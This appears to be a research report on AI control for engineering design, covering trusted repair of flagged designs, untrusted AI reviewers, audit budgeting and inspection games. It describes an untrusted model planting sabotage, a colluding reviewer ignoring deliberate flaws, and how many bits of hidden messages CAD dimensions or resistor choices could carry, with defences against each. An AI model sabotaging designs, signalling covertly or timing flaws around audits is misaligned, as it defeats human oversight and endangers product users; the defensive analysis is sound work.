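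Clarkson, Simons and Eckert (2004) developed this method with Westland Helicopters, which was partly redesigning its EH101 helicopter for each new customer. According to Cambridge Advanced Modeller's *Change prediction for an EH101 helicopter*, balance and vibration tie the subsystems together, and a fully modular helicopter would have cost too much. The researchers interviewed engineers, ran group exercises and collected examples of redesigns. *Predicting change propagation in complex design* (2001) first described the method.

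*Can Change Prediction Help Prioritise Redesign Work in Future Engineering Systems?* (Wynn, Caldwell and Clarkson, 2010) later used the same matrix and random numbers to simulate how far a change can spread. The simulation allowed changes to return to subsystems that had already changed. For some subsystems the likelihoods add up to more than one, so a change there causes more than one further change on average. Some simulations would not finish in a reasonable time, so the researchers stopped each chain after ten steps. Their four illustrations still range from 3 to 400 changes. The largest figures are probably too high, because real engineers would try to contain the spread.

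The effects can also come late. *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems* (Giffin and colleagues, 2009) examined 41,500 change requests from the eight-year design of a large sensor system. Change activity peaked late in the programme, when engineers put the subsystems together and tested them.

Unrecorded links between components are the most dangerous for a trusted model. *Predictability of Change in Engineering* (Eckert, Clarkson and Earl, 2005) describes a diesel engine company that tried to replace a metal temperature sensor with a cheaper plastic one. The metal sensor had also been earthing a neighbouring component, which the engineers remembered only when the prototype engine failed. A CAD clash check would have missed the problem because the shapes did not clash. Even a helicopter's deputy chief engineers, who are expected to have the best overview in their team, understand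 only 50 to 70 per cent of the helicopter in detail.

A matrix helps only if it contains such links and records what they carry. *Using a crossdomain product model to support engineering change management* (2020) points out that a table of likelihoods does not show which interface causes a change to spread. An entry reading "carries the earth connection" would have been more useful than a likelihood of 0.3. Software can fill in part of the matrix. *Coordinating integration of multidisciplinary design analysis and optimisation codes* (2026) notes that modern design frameworks typically derive the matrix from the inputs and outputs of their calculation models. This method would find every calculation that uses the arm's thickness, but miss an earth connection that no model includes.

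Spare room can stop a change from spreading. Brahma and Wynn (2023), in *Concepts of change propagation analysis in engineering design*, list design margins among the things that absorb changes. If the gap above the arm had been 4 mm, the extra millimetre would have caused no problem. But each repair uses up some of the margin, so there may be none left for the next one.

### Late changes to chips and CAD models

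Chip designers make small, late repairs through a formal procedure called an engineering change order, which modifies part of a finished netlist or layout and leaves the rest in place. This avoids repeating the whole process from RTL. Many chips contain spare gates for such repairs. If connecting them requires only wiring changes, the factory can keep its transistor-layer masks and replace only some of the metal-layer masks.

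Netlist repair suits trusted editing well. The trusted model corrects the RTL, software works out a small patch for the netlist, and an equivalence checker compares the patched netlist with the corrected RTL. Users can also prove that the repair has not changed the behavior of outputs it should not affect. They have to repeat the timing and layout checks, because a new wire can slow down a signal unrelated to the fault.

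Mechanical CAD has no such proof, and its files can be fragile. In a file with a feature history, later features depend on earlier ones. A rounding, for example, refers to an edge that an earlier operation created. If the trusted model edits that operation, the edge may disappear and the software reports an error. Sometimes the software instead attaches the rounding to a different edge without reporting a problem.

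A CAD model can also rebuild without errors and still not contain the repair. Suppose the cantilever has a pocket in its top face, and the history defines the pocket as ending 2 mm above the underside. Thickening the arm from 5 to 6 mm then makes the pocket 1 mm deeper and leaves its floor 2 mm thick. If the highest stress is in that floor, the change barely reduces it. The trusted model should therefore measure the rebuilt solid. It can often avoid the problem by adding material as a new feature at the end of the history.

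### Splitting up the code before repairing it

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *CorrectRTL* that a language model asked to correct a whole RTL design may find the fault and then damage correct code around it. They therefore split the design into small blocks before any repair begins, though they do not measure how often this damage happens.

For each block, a model turns the specification into an instruction, then writes the code and an assertion, a short property that the block must satisfy. A formal tool checks the assertion and, if it fails, returns an example of the failure. The model then diagnoses the fault, plans a change and rewrites only that block. The cycle stops when every assertion holds or after three rounds.

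On 200 designs averaging 120 lines, the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got right rose from 20.5 to 49 per cent. Most of the improvement came before any repair. Splitting up the specification with advice for each type of circuit raised the share to 28 per cent, and showing the model examples of similar code raised it to 40. Repair then added nine points by fixing about 15 per cent of the designs that were still wrong.

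In every version of the method that included repair, at most 0.4 per cent of designs got worse. This supports repairing one block at a time, but it doesn't show how much of the safety comes from splitting the design into blocks, because there was no matching test of whole-design repair.

The assertions are a weaker part of the method. They exposed a fault in only 68 per cent of the faulty designs, so a design can satisfy all of them and still be wrong. A design repaired this way should keep its flag until it has passed the firm's other checks. If the designer is untrusted, the trusted model should also write the assertions and the new code.

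### A procedure for repairs

The cantilever and *CorrectRTL* suggest a procedure that a firm could apply to most flagged designs:

1. **Freeze the interfaces.** Before the repair, trusted software records what other parts depend on, such as bolt holes, pins, the allowed space, mass and current. For the cantilever, this includes the 2 mm gap to the circuit board.
2. **Limit the edit.** A person or a fixed rule names the features or blocks that the trusted model may change. Software compares the files afterwards and rejects the repair if anything else is different.
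3. **Rerun the affected checks.** The design structure matrix shows which expensive analyses to repeat. Since the matrix may lack a link, the cheap checks should run on the whole product every time. The monitor also scores the repaired design again.
4. **Escalate if the change spreads.** If the repair breaks a frozen interface, needs a change in a second part or fails three times, the trusted model stops. An engineer then decides whether to allow a larger change or to defer.

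The 6 mm arm fails at the first step because it leaves only a 1.5 mm gap. Widening the arm to 29 mm keeps the gap, but the arm no longer fits if it sits between two ribs 25 mm apart. Any further attempt would mean moving the board or a rib, so the design goes to an engineer. This kind of limit also stops a weak model from trying to fix one fault through a series of small, plausible changes that nobody has reviewed together.

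The firm should keep the original version of a flagged design and the reason it was flagged, because a repair can make the product safe while erasing the best evidence that the designer was sabotaging it.

### Flaws that no local edit can remove

Some flaws lie in the architecture, the way a product divides its functions among its parts. Suppose a machine has two temperature sensors so that it can tolerate the failure of one, but both draw power from the same regulator. Even if every component is sound and correctly rated, a regulator failure can disable both sensors. Replacing either sensor or fitting a better regulator doesn't remove this single point of failure. The repair is a second power supply, which needs space, wiring and probably a new board layout. A trusted model that may change only one block cannot make that repair.

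A local edit may even hide an architectural flaw. If the monitor flags a regulator for running too hot, fitting a larger one passes the check but leaves the shared supply in place. Warning signs include a fault that returns in another form after each repair and a repair that keeps requiring changes to several parts at once. But an architectural flaw may produce neither sign, so somebody has to look for it directly, for example by asking of each part what else would stop working if it failed.

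That review takes the least effort when the agent has written only a proposal or plan. A firm could go further by having people supply the architecture, or taking it from an approved earlier product, and letting the strong but untrusted model design parts within it. The firm would lose some of that model's best ideas, but each part would have fixed interfaces, so the firm would have a better chance of replacing or repairing it without disturbing the rest.

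## Untrusted monitoring and messages hidden in design choices

Untrusted monitoring uses a second instance of a model to review the first instance's designs, because the model that produced an unusual design is often the one best able to interpret it. But the second instance may make the same honest mistakes as the first, or deliberately let an intentional flaw pass.

### Reviewers that run on the designer's model

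Developers already use this arrangement for ordinary quality control. *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (Noori Zadeh, Prasad and Elamien, 2026) describes a group of agents that designed a filter circuit for wearable heart monitors, from the choice of circuit to the chip layout. All the agents run on Claude Opus 5. The sign-off verifier generates a new netlist from each finished circuit and simulates it again, so it does not rely on the designer's results. The layout reviewer rebuilds the layout and reruns the rule checks. Neither may repair a design, and the layout reviewer refuses to review a layout program that it wrote.

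The layout went through 14 versions and three rounds of review. Noori Zadeh and colleagues do not count the reviewers' findings separately, but ordinary software caught most of the errors they mention. A symmetry check found a contact 5 nanometres out of place, and layout-versus-schematic software found shorted wires and missing capacitor plates. The agents also fixed a fault in their measuring program, which had reported a phase lag of 320.7 degrees as 368.6. The specification required at least 330 degrees, so the correction disqualified the strongest candidate.

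Another problem was discovered only after sign-off, when a human reviewer asked for an algebraic analysis of the circuit. In 7 of 45 combinations of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature, the filter's response changed in a way that testing one condition at a time would miss. The agents had sized the components with a simpler model that omits this effect.

*A3D* (Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns slow parts of scientific programs into designs for hardware accelerators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs all the agents, and every specialist agent has its own verifier. To measure what the verifiers contribute, the researchers repeated one stage, in which agents rewrite a piece of code so that chip-design software can process it, with Qwen3.5-27B in every role. With verifiers, the success rate rose from 75 per cent (45 of 60 runs) to 97 per cent (29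 of 30), and the average cost of a run rose from $4.07 to $7.33.

The stage has six steps, so the verifiers inspected 180 pieces of work. They rejected 15 on first inspection, 14 of them in the two steps that change memory access and number formats throughout the code. On another program, a verifier found a pointer, a kind of memory reference, that the specialist should have removed. Unfinished work like this is fairly easy to check for. The experiment also had no version in which the specialists rechecked their own work, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempt.

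Deciding whether finished work is correct is much harder. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten current models as reviewers of software changes written by the same ten models. Half the changes were correct and half were faulty. Seven reviewers were lenient and caught only 5 to 23 per cent of the faulty changes. The other three rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. No reviewer's catch rate exceeded its false alarm rate by more than 15 percentage points. The faulty changes were hard cases because the agents that wrote them had already submitted them as finished. A reviewer in a design firm would also be checking work that its designer had submitted as finished.

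### Blind spots that the designer and reviewer share

The value of a second instance depends on how often it is wrong when the designer is wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this kind of similarity with a quantity that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the designer and reviewer each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82 per cent of the questions, and the reviewer would miss 10 per cent of the designer's mistakes. If they agree on 91 per cent, κ is 0.5 and the reviewer misses 55 per cent of the designer's mistakes, even though its overall accuracy is still 90 per cent. The full measure also accounts for how likely each model is to give each wrong answer.

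Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for Llama). The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

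A model from another developer is only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Sharing a developer raised that rate by only about two percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. Models may share more errors in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

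Some pairs of models are less likely than others to make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed the written answers of 38 models in pairs. Two answers that take up much less space compressed together than separately share a lot of structure. Pairs of models with little shared structure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs with a lot. The test takes little compute, so a firm could use it to shortlist reviewers, though the association is modest and comes from exam-style questions.

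*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may come as much from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer as from its being a different model. Song, the preprint's only author, could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

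Self-review results vary so much between models that a firm would have to test the model it uses. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested models that convert old Python programs to the modern version of the language. On average, the models caught about 68 per cent of the changes in behaviour that they had introduced by accident. The model that introduced the most caught all of them, while another model caught none of its own. In some reviews, the model correctly described how division differs between the two versions and then approved code that got it wrong. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that self-review helped GPT-5.5 but did little for Claude Opus 4.7, possibly because Opus had already caught most of what a reviewer could find.

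A firm can address shared blind spots with ordinary measures: using a reviewer from a different model family and requiring analyses that the designer did not choose. The algebraic analysis of the filter helped because the designer had not chosen it.

### A reviewer that recognises the flaw and says nothing

Neither the filter study nor *A3D* considers a reviewer that sees a deliberate flaw and does not report it. This possibility makes a flag from an untrusted reviewer more useful than a pass. If the reviewer reports that a capacitor's voltage rating is too low, an expert can confirm it in a minute, but nobody can confirm a pass without repeating the review. Users should therefore let the untrusted reviewer add designs to the audit list but never let it remove one that the trusted monitor has flagged. The main drawback is that false flags can use up the audit budget.

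Users can test the reviewer's honesty with planted flaws, and will soon catch a reviewer that ignores every flaw. The test fails if the reviewer can tell planted flaws from the designer's own, for instance by a sign the designer left in the design. Users therefore want the design to have as few places as possible where the designer could leave such a sign.

The first step is to close the open channels between the two instances. Two of the agents in the filter study start with up to 20 kilobytes (160,000 bits) of notes from earlier work, and the layout reviewer proposes a fix with each finding. Both practices make sense for design quality, but under the assumptions of AI control they let the two instances exchange almost anything. A safer reviewer starts a new session with only the design, human-written requirements and results from trusted software. It returns a score and the locations of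 suspected flaws, and a trusted model or engineer works out the repairs.

This isolation need not make reviews worse. In Song's review experiment, reviews in a fresh session without the earlier conversation did slightly better than reviews in the original session, though the difference was not significant.

### How much a design could carry

Even an isolated reviewer still reads the design, and a design contains many choices with no effect on how the product works. Information theory gives an upper limit on what they could carry. If the designer can choose freely among n₁ options for the first feature, n₂ for the second and so on, the capacity in bits is:

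C = log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + … + log₂ nₖ

Suppose a part has 30 dimensions that could each vary by a millimetre without anybody noticing, and the CAD file records them to a hundredth of a millimetre. Each dimension can then take 100 values, which can encode about 6.6 bits, so the part can hold a hidden message of 199 bits. Rounding each dimension to one of two allowed values reduces this to 30 bits.

Electronic parts offer similar room. Suppose a circuit board has 20 resistors that only hold idle signals at a fixed voltage, and any value from 10 kΩ to just under 100 kΩ would work. Manufacturers sell resistors in standard series of preferred numbers, which contain between 3 and 192 values in such a range. The choice of series determines the capacity:

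| Free choices | Options for each | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dimensions in steps of 0.01 mm | 100 | 199 bits |
| 30 dimensions, rounded | 2 | 30 bits |
| 20 resistors from the E96 series | 96 | 132 bits |
| 20 resistors from the E12 series | 12 | 72 bits |
| 20 resistors from the E3 series | 3 | 32 bits |
| 20 resistors, one approved value | 1 | 0 bits |

Even after rounding, thirty bits can still distinguish about a billion designs, and ten are enough for a signal that would appear by chance in only one design out of a thousand. To close the channel, users have to allow only one option for nearly every free choice. The usable capacity of a real part is lower than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that every combination is acceptable and that the reviewer can read each value exactly.

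Research on ownership marks shows that a CAD file can also carry information outside its dimensions. Ohbuchi and Masuda argue for using such marks to protect design data in *Managing CAD Data as a Multimedia Data Type Using Digital Watermarking*. In *Information Hiding in Boundary Representation Geometric Models*, Salamon (2011) developed a mark for solid models that carries a short text without changing the model's shape or the file's size. Neither a picture of the part nor a comparison of volume, surface area and centroid would reveal it. Salamon's mark shows that an engineer can inspect a part carefully and still miss a mark, but it is not evidence that AI models leave marks of their own accord, because it needs a program written for the purpose.

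### Removing free choices, and the engineering cost

The easiest defence is to put every design into a canonical form before review. For a netlist, trusted software can delete the comments, replace the designer's names with standard ones and list the components in a fixed order. Thirty different components can appear in about 2.7 × 10³² orders, so sorting them removes up to 108 bits of hidden information without changing the circuit. The reviewer loses names and comments that might have explained what a component is for, but the firm can keep those for its engineers.

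For a CAD model, the equivalent is to translate the file into another format or rebuild the solid. Salamon reports that the ownership mark works particularly well where nobody translates the files, which suggests that translation would damage some marks. After either step, users have to confirm that the shape survived.

Limiting a design to preferred sizes leaves fewer dimensions to choose from but can add material. The lightest version of the steel bracket discussed earlier has an arm 8 mm wide and 13 mm tall. If the firm allows only heights in multiples of 5 mm, the arm has to be 15 mm tall and its mass rises from 82 to 94 g. In one of the *A3D* accelerators, the agents reduced four kinds of number from 64 bits each to 17, 21, 22 and 45 bits. If only widths of 16, 32 and 64 bits were available, the hardware would need 32, 32, 32 and 64 bits, which is 52 per cent more in total.

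A fixed rule can often avoid this waste. The *A3D* agents looked for the smallest width that still gave correct results. If trusted software ran that search, the designer could not choose the width, and the hardware would stay small. The filter study already uses an optimiser to set 25 numerical layout parameters for the smallest area. With 100 possible values each, those parameters could have carried 166 bits. For AI control, the users would have to run the optimiser and set the search limits themselves, because the agents wrote the layout program that it adjusts.

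Any rounding has to come before the final checks. The filter's designers rounded the transistor widths to values the factory allows, and software confirmed that the connections had not changed. That check does not cover performance, so the rounded circuit also needs a new simulation.

Approved parts lists have no drawback where the exact value doesn't matter, as with the 20 resistors, and they may save money because the firm stocks fewer parts. Elsewhere they can reduce accuracy. For example, a voltage regulator might have an output of 0.8 × (1 + R₁/R₂) volts. To get 3.3 V with R₂ fixed at 10 kΩ, the nearest E12 value for R₁ is 33 kΩ, which gives 3.44 V. If R₂ can change too, an R₁ of 47 kΩ and an R₂ of 15 kΩ give 3.31 V. Trusted software could search the list for the most accurate pair and break any ties with a fixed rule.

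Tolerances are another free choice. In the earlier example of a slot that holds three parts, the gap is 0.25 mm, so the parts always fit if the four tolerances add up to less than that, and countless combinations do. A trusted tool can apply one rule, such as ±0.05 mm for each part, but some parts will then need more precise machining than they would with a well-chosen mix. A better tool would use the factory's costs to find the cheapest combination, but somebody would have to supply and maintain the cost data.

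Redrawing goes further than the other defences. Trusted software or an engineer makes a new drawing of the part, and the reviewer sees only that. The new drawing can be coarser than the product, for example with every dimension rounded to the nearest half millimetre. Only the drawing is rounded, so the product need not get heavier. The reviewer could still easily see that a corner radius was 1 mm instead of 5 mm, but not that a shaft was 0.02 mm too thick, so trusted software has to check fits and other fine dimensions in the original file. If the new drawing contains a mistake, the reviewer may report a flaw that the product doesn't have or miss one that it does.

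### Choices that have to stay

Some choices cannot be standardised because the product depends on them. When the agents in the filter study enlarged every transistor in one candidate circuit, the phase lag fell by 21 degrees and the circuit failed its specification. Enlarging only the transistors that set the operating current made the circuit less sensitive to manufacturing variation and kept the phase lag above the minimum. A rule requiring all transistors to be the same size would have ruled out this solution.

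The same is true of a circuit's overall arrangement, a bracket's path between its supports, and wall thicknesses and radii where stress is high. The filter has 41.6 per cent less noise than the reference design at about the same power, mostly because the agents found a better circuit. A firm that allowed only approved circuits would have prevented the agents from hiding messages in the choice of circuit, but it would also have lost the main reason to use a strong model.

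Engineers can decide which choices to keep by measuring how much each restriction would worsen the design. In the filter study, a human had approved rows of dummy transistors in the layout, then dropped them after the optimiser found that they took up 5.6 per cent of the area. A firm could remove a free choice wherever the penalty is 5.6 per cent or less, and accept that choices with larger penalties remain.

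Some capacity for hidden messages always remains, so users still need to plant flaws to test whether the reviewer is honest. The best starting point is a real design by the untrusted model that experts have found sound, because a design from another source might lack whatever sign the reviewer looks for. An engineer or trusted software then inserts a flaw, and the design is converted to canonical form and redrawn like any other. The noise filter's designers tested their software similarly by swapping one transistor for a high-voltage type. The default netlist comparison passed the altered circuit, but a stricter one caught it. Inventing a realistic flaw to test an AI reviewer takes more expert time, and the firm has to make sure nobody builds the flawed version.

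The firm can also submit the same design twice in separate sessions, once as the designer wrote it and once redrawn. If the reviewer flags only the redrawn version, the redrawing may have introduced a mistake, or something in the original may have affected the verdict. Even honest AI reviewers are inconsistent, so the firm first has to measure how often verdicts on sound designs change between two identical submissions. If verdicts differ much more often between original and redrawn versions, the firm has reason to audit the designs that the reviewer has already passed.

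## Spending an audit budget when the truth comes late

Monitoring, resampling and redrawing can all leave a firm with more suspicious designs than its experts can audit. With physical products, the firm may not learn for years whether it audited the right ones, so it has to choose which designs to audit with little feedback on its earlier choices.

### From a solver run to a field record

An audit can use several kinds of evidence, ranging from inexpensive predictions to ground truth. A solver run takes little more than computer time, but it shows only that a model of the design stays within its limits, provided the inputs are right. Expert reviewers can notice what the model leaves out, such as a load case. A prototype shows whether one unit works under the conditions the testers chose, and a qualification test exposes a sample of units to specified stresses such as heat, vibration and repeated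 loading. Only field records cover real use, including conditions nobody thought of, but they begin after the product goes on sale.

For chips, the price rises steeply at the prototype because the factory needs a mask set, the stencils used to form each layer of the chip. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a mask set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for the older 90 to 45 nm processes, over $1 million at 28 nm, over $10 million at 7 nm and approaching $40 million at 3 nm. Lecture slides by Baas cite similar figures from AMD's chief technology officer in 2016, with $2 million at 28 nm and $8 to 10 million at 7 nm.

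The masks may not be the largest loss. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, a lithography expert repeats a colleague's point that a mask set of $10 to 20 million is "just a tax" when a complex chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to design. Masks are a much larger share of the investment in cheap consumer and car chips. A firm budgeting for an audit before manufacture should count the wasted months as well as the masks.

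Mechanical prototypes have no comparable standard price. A test bracket may take an afternoon to make, but a full-scale prototype of the wind turbine foundation would be a major construction project.

| Evidence | What a pass establishes | Example of cost or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Solver run | A model of the design stays within its limits | Computer time |
| Expert review | Specialists find no fault in the design or its analysis | Three rounds of questions for the turbine foundation's concept |
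| Prototype | One unit works under the tested conditions | Under three hours for the notch filter; over $10 million in masks for a 7 nm chip |
| Qualification test | A sample of units survives specified stresses | 299 units to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence |
| Field record | The product works in real use | About 12 years from production to recall for a General Motors ignition switch |

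### Chips that work the first time

Most chips fail in some way at the prototype stage. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) summarises the latest survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, in which only 5 per cent of respondents on custom-chip projects reported that their first manufactured version succeeded. The figure for 2024 was 14.4 per cent, which Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* called the lowest in more than twenty years.

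The exact size of the fall is uncertain. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports 320 participants on such projects, so 5 per cent is about 16 people. Many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are unusually complex, and a change in recruitment in 2024 makes comparisons with earlier surveys less reliable. Siemens, which sells verification software, does not claim to know the cause.

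Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points to interactions between parts of the system as a cause of product failures. Every block can be correct, every formal property can pass and the software can start in emulation, and the product can still fail when firmware, power and workload interact in the real chip. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since verification takes roughly half of project time.

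This high failure rate makes a failed prototype weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose a firm estimates a 1 per cent chance that a chip has been sabotaged. If 95 per cent of honest designs fail the first time and a sabotaged one always does, a failure raises that estimate only to 1.05 per cent. The firm learns much more by tracing the failure to its cause, so the audit budget has to cover that work too.

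### The General Motors ignition switch

A defect can also come to light late even when the early evidence is clear and easy to get. Around 2001, General Motors (GM) was preparing an ignition switch that turned too easily out of the "run" position. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, the specification called for a torque of 20 newton-centimetres, plus or minus 5. In February 2002, an engineer at the supplier reported a torque as low as 9.5. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, tests of a prototype had shown the shortfall and the responsible engineer approved the switch anyway.

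MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that a Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on GM's test track in 2004 when the driver's knee brushed the key fob. Customers' cars stalled too. GM's engineers decided that stalling was not a safety problem, and the company rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The engineers had missed that the ignition switch could disable the front airbags when it left the "run" position. GM knew this by spring 2012 but did not tell its regulator until February 2014, when it began a recall that grew to more than two million cars.

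GM has acknowledged 15 deaths. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124, according to Fortune (2015).

The faulty ignition switch was not sabotage. GM blamed "a pattern of incompetence and neglect", as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch* reports, and the criminal charges concerned the later concealment. But a deliberate flaw of the same kind could have stayed in the cars just as long.

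More audits might not have helped, because a cheap test had found the fault in time. A failed test has to block a release until someone outside the project approves the release. The case also shows that an engineer who looks at one part alone can underestimate the consequences of a flaw. Improved keys for all 2.6 million cars would have cost less than $2.6 million, while GM set aside $625 million for victims and forfeited $900 million.

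### Catching at least one flawed design

Suppose a firm has 500 designs and audits 25 at random. If one design is flawed, the chance of auditing it is 5 per cent. If k of N designs are flawed and the firm audits n, the chance of including at least one flawed design is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

With five flawed designs, the chance of auditing at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take 225 audits, nearly half of the designs.

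Finding one of the five can be enough if it looks deliberate, because the firm can then stop and examine the other 499. If it looks like an ordinary mistake, the firm will probably correct it and release the other four.

The formula assumes that an audit always finds the flaw. If the auditors find it only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of catching a single flawed design falls from 5 to 4 per cent, and the chance of catching at least one of five falls from 23 to 19 per cent.

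Repeated monthly audits improve the chance of catching a flawed design, but slowly. If the untrusted model puts flaws in five of 500 designs every month, perfect random audits will take 4.4 months on average to catch one. By then, the model will have produced about 22 flawed designs.

### Tests without a failure

Physical tests have a similar sampling problem, because units of the same design differ slightly. If each unit survives a test with probability R, all n units survive with probability Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, a firm needs enough units for Rⁿ to be no more than 1 − C. If none of them fails, the required number is:

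n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95 per cent confidence, this gives:

| Reliability to show | Units, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The last two numbers also appeared in Tan's acceptance test for AI-made designs, where each trial was a design instead of a unit. Showing 99 per cent reliability takes 299 units if none fail and 473 if one does. Three prototypes may be all a firm can afford, and if all three survive, they show only that reliability is at least 37 per cent.

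The formula suits faults that vary from unit to unit, such as weak solder joints. A design flaw is present in every unit, so testing one or two may be enough to find it if the test includes the condition that exposes it. Otherwise, all 299 can pass. A firm worried about the design should therefore spend more on varying the test conditions and less on repeating one test.

### The limit on very high reliability

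Aircraft and other life-critical systems may need a failure probability as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate what it would take to show this by test. The mean time to failure would be:

μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

A test of one unit would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure. With 10,000 units, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years, and one failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

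Correcting faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The limit is less severe for a system that acts rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days. Few mechanical tests can run that fast, because parts need time to heat up, corrode or crack.

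Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Suppose an observer starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it work for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will work for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 trouble-free hours, it has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000.

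Engineers usually start with some knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini list several grounds for confidence that are stronger in physical engineering than in software, including safety margins, prototypes and small changes to proven designs. A bracket that holds twice its normal load will very probably hold the normal load, whereas a program that handles a large input may still fail on a smaller one. But an untrusted model is most useful for new kinds of design, where experience with earlier products helps least.

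A good record also gives only limited assurance. After n successes in n attempts, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes. Like Tan's acceptance test, this estimate assumes that later designs resemble the earlier ones.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini maintain that the basic limit still holds, although they reject any fixed number for it. Fast computers now allow very long simulated tests, but this moves the doubt to the test equipment and the program that judges the results. If the designer is untrusted, someone else should supply both.

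### Audits when the designer knows the policy

A firm that audits at random treats flaws as if they were scattered by chance, but a designer who plants flaws deliberately may know how the firm chooses its audits. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, model an inspector with limited resources and a party that may break the rules when it benefits from doing so. *Inspection games* by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) traces the field to arms-control problems of the 1960s.

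*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If the fare is f and the fine is b, the best probability of checking a passenger is f/b, which is 5 per cent for a €3 fare and a €60 fine. With fewer checks, passengers save money on average by travelling without a ticket, and extra checks cost money without changing the incentive. Munich's inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that this was partly because the checks weren't purely random and habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors.

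The same reasoning gives a general threshold for deterrence. If an undetected violation brings a gain of d and a detected one a loss of b, breaking the rules doesn't pay when:

chance of detection > d / (b + d)

If the gain and loss are equal, the inspector has to detect more than half of violations. If the loss is 19 times the gain, 5 per cent is enough.

It is unclear what b would be for an AI model. A firm can stop using the model or have its developer retrain it, but the model might not give up a chance of sabotage to avoid this. If it wouldn't, b is zero and no detection rate below 100 per cent deters it. A firm should therefore plan its audits to catch flaws and not rely on deterrence.

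Random audits are useful even if they don't deter anyone. If a firm audits only the 25 designs with the highest suspicion scores, it will miss any flawed design with a low score. Choosing some audits at random gives every design some chance of being audited, however much the designer knows about the scoring.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, considers an inspected party that can count the inspector's visits. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use in ten months, and the loss from being caught equals the gain from succeeding. The best policy is to visit in the first month with probability 1/11. If the visit remains unused, the probability rises to 1/10 in the second month, 1/9 in the third and so on, with a certain visit in the tenth. Somebody who waits for the visit and then breaks the rules still succeeds 82 per cent of the time, because no further visit can follow.

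A firm should therefore keep some audits in reserve until the end of each budget period and not tell the untrusted model which designs it has audited. The policy can be public, but the model need not know how much of the budget remains. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who commits to the random schedule in advance does better, because the other party then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. The schedule also does not depend on the number of past violations, which helps because a firm cannot know how many flaws it has missed.

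Auditing every design with equal probability would still waste audits. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where violators have more to gain, because violations concentrate there. For sabotage, the best available guide to that gain is usually the harm a flaw could do, so a safety-critical part should be more likely to be audited than a decorative cover.

### How many designs go out before the first result

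The longer the truth takes, the more designs the firm releases without it. Suppose the firm releases 200 designs a month, of which 1 per cent are flawed, and does not wait for results. The delays in this table are assumptions:

| Evidence | Delay | Designs released before the first result | Flawed designs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver rerun | 1 day | 7 | 0.07 |
| Expert review | 2 weeks | 92 | 0.9 |
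| Prototype | 2 months | 400 | 4 |
| Qualification test | 6 months | 1,200 | 12 |
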